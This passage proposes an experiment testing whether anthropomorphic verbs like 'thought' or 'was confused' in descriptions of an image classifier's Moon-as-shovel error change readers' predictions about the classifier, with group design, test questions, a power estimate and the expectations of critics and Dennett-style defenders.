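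A better study would use a real classifier, so that researchers could check whether readers' beliefs were true. Except for some of the wording, everyone would read the same page about the classifier, including an account of the Moon photograph. One group would read that the network "thought" the picture showed a shovel, and another that it gave "shovel" the highest score. Half of each group would also read that the network "was confused", and the other half that it returned the wrong label.

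A fifth group would read the plainest version plus three facts: the same picture always gets the same label, wrong labels can have high scores, and the background can determine the label. This group would serve the same purpose as the people who read the warning articles. If even these facts did not change the answers, the test would be too insensitive to show whether wording matters.

Participants would then answer questions that the classifier's own output can settle:

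- Would the network give the Moon photograph a different label if someone ran it again?
- When the network is wrong, is its highest score usually low?
- Which of 20 new photographs will it label incorrectly?
- Which of those photographs are worth paying a person to check?

The photographs should include some that people find hard but the classifier labels correctly, and some that people find easy but the classifier gets wrong. Otherwise a reader who expects human-like mistakes could score well by luck. If scores varied about as much as in Glasgow and colleagues' final block, the researchers would need about 170 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference between groups of half a photograph out of 20.

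The researchers could answer the critics' other objections by repeating the study in several sessions over a few months, and with doctors who use classifiers at work. They could also give engineers a report of the shovel error in either wording and ask them what they would test next. If those who read "confused" were less likely to suggest checking the background, this would support McDermott's complaint.

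Critics would expect people who read "confused" to predict more often that a second run would change the label, or that the score would be low. If those people also chose worse photographs to check, using the word would cause practical harm. Defenders who follow Dennett would expect people who read "thought" to predict the network's mistakes at least as well as everyone else. If only the three facts improved the predictions, writers could worry less about their choice of verb and more about including the facts.
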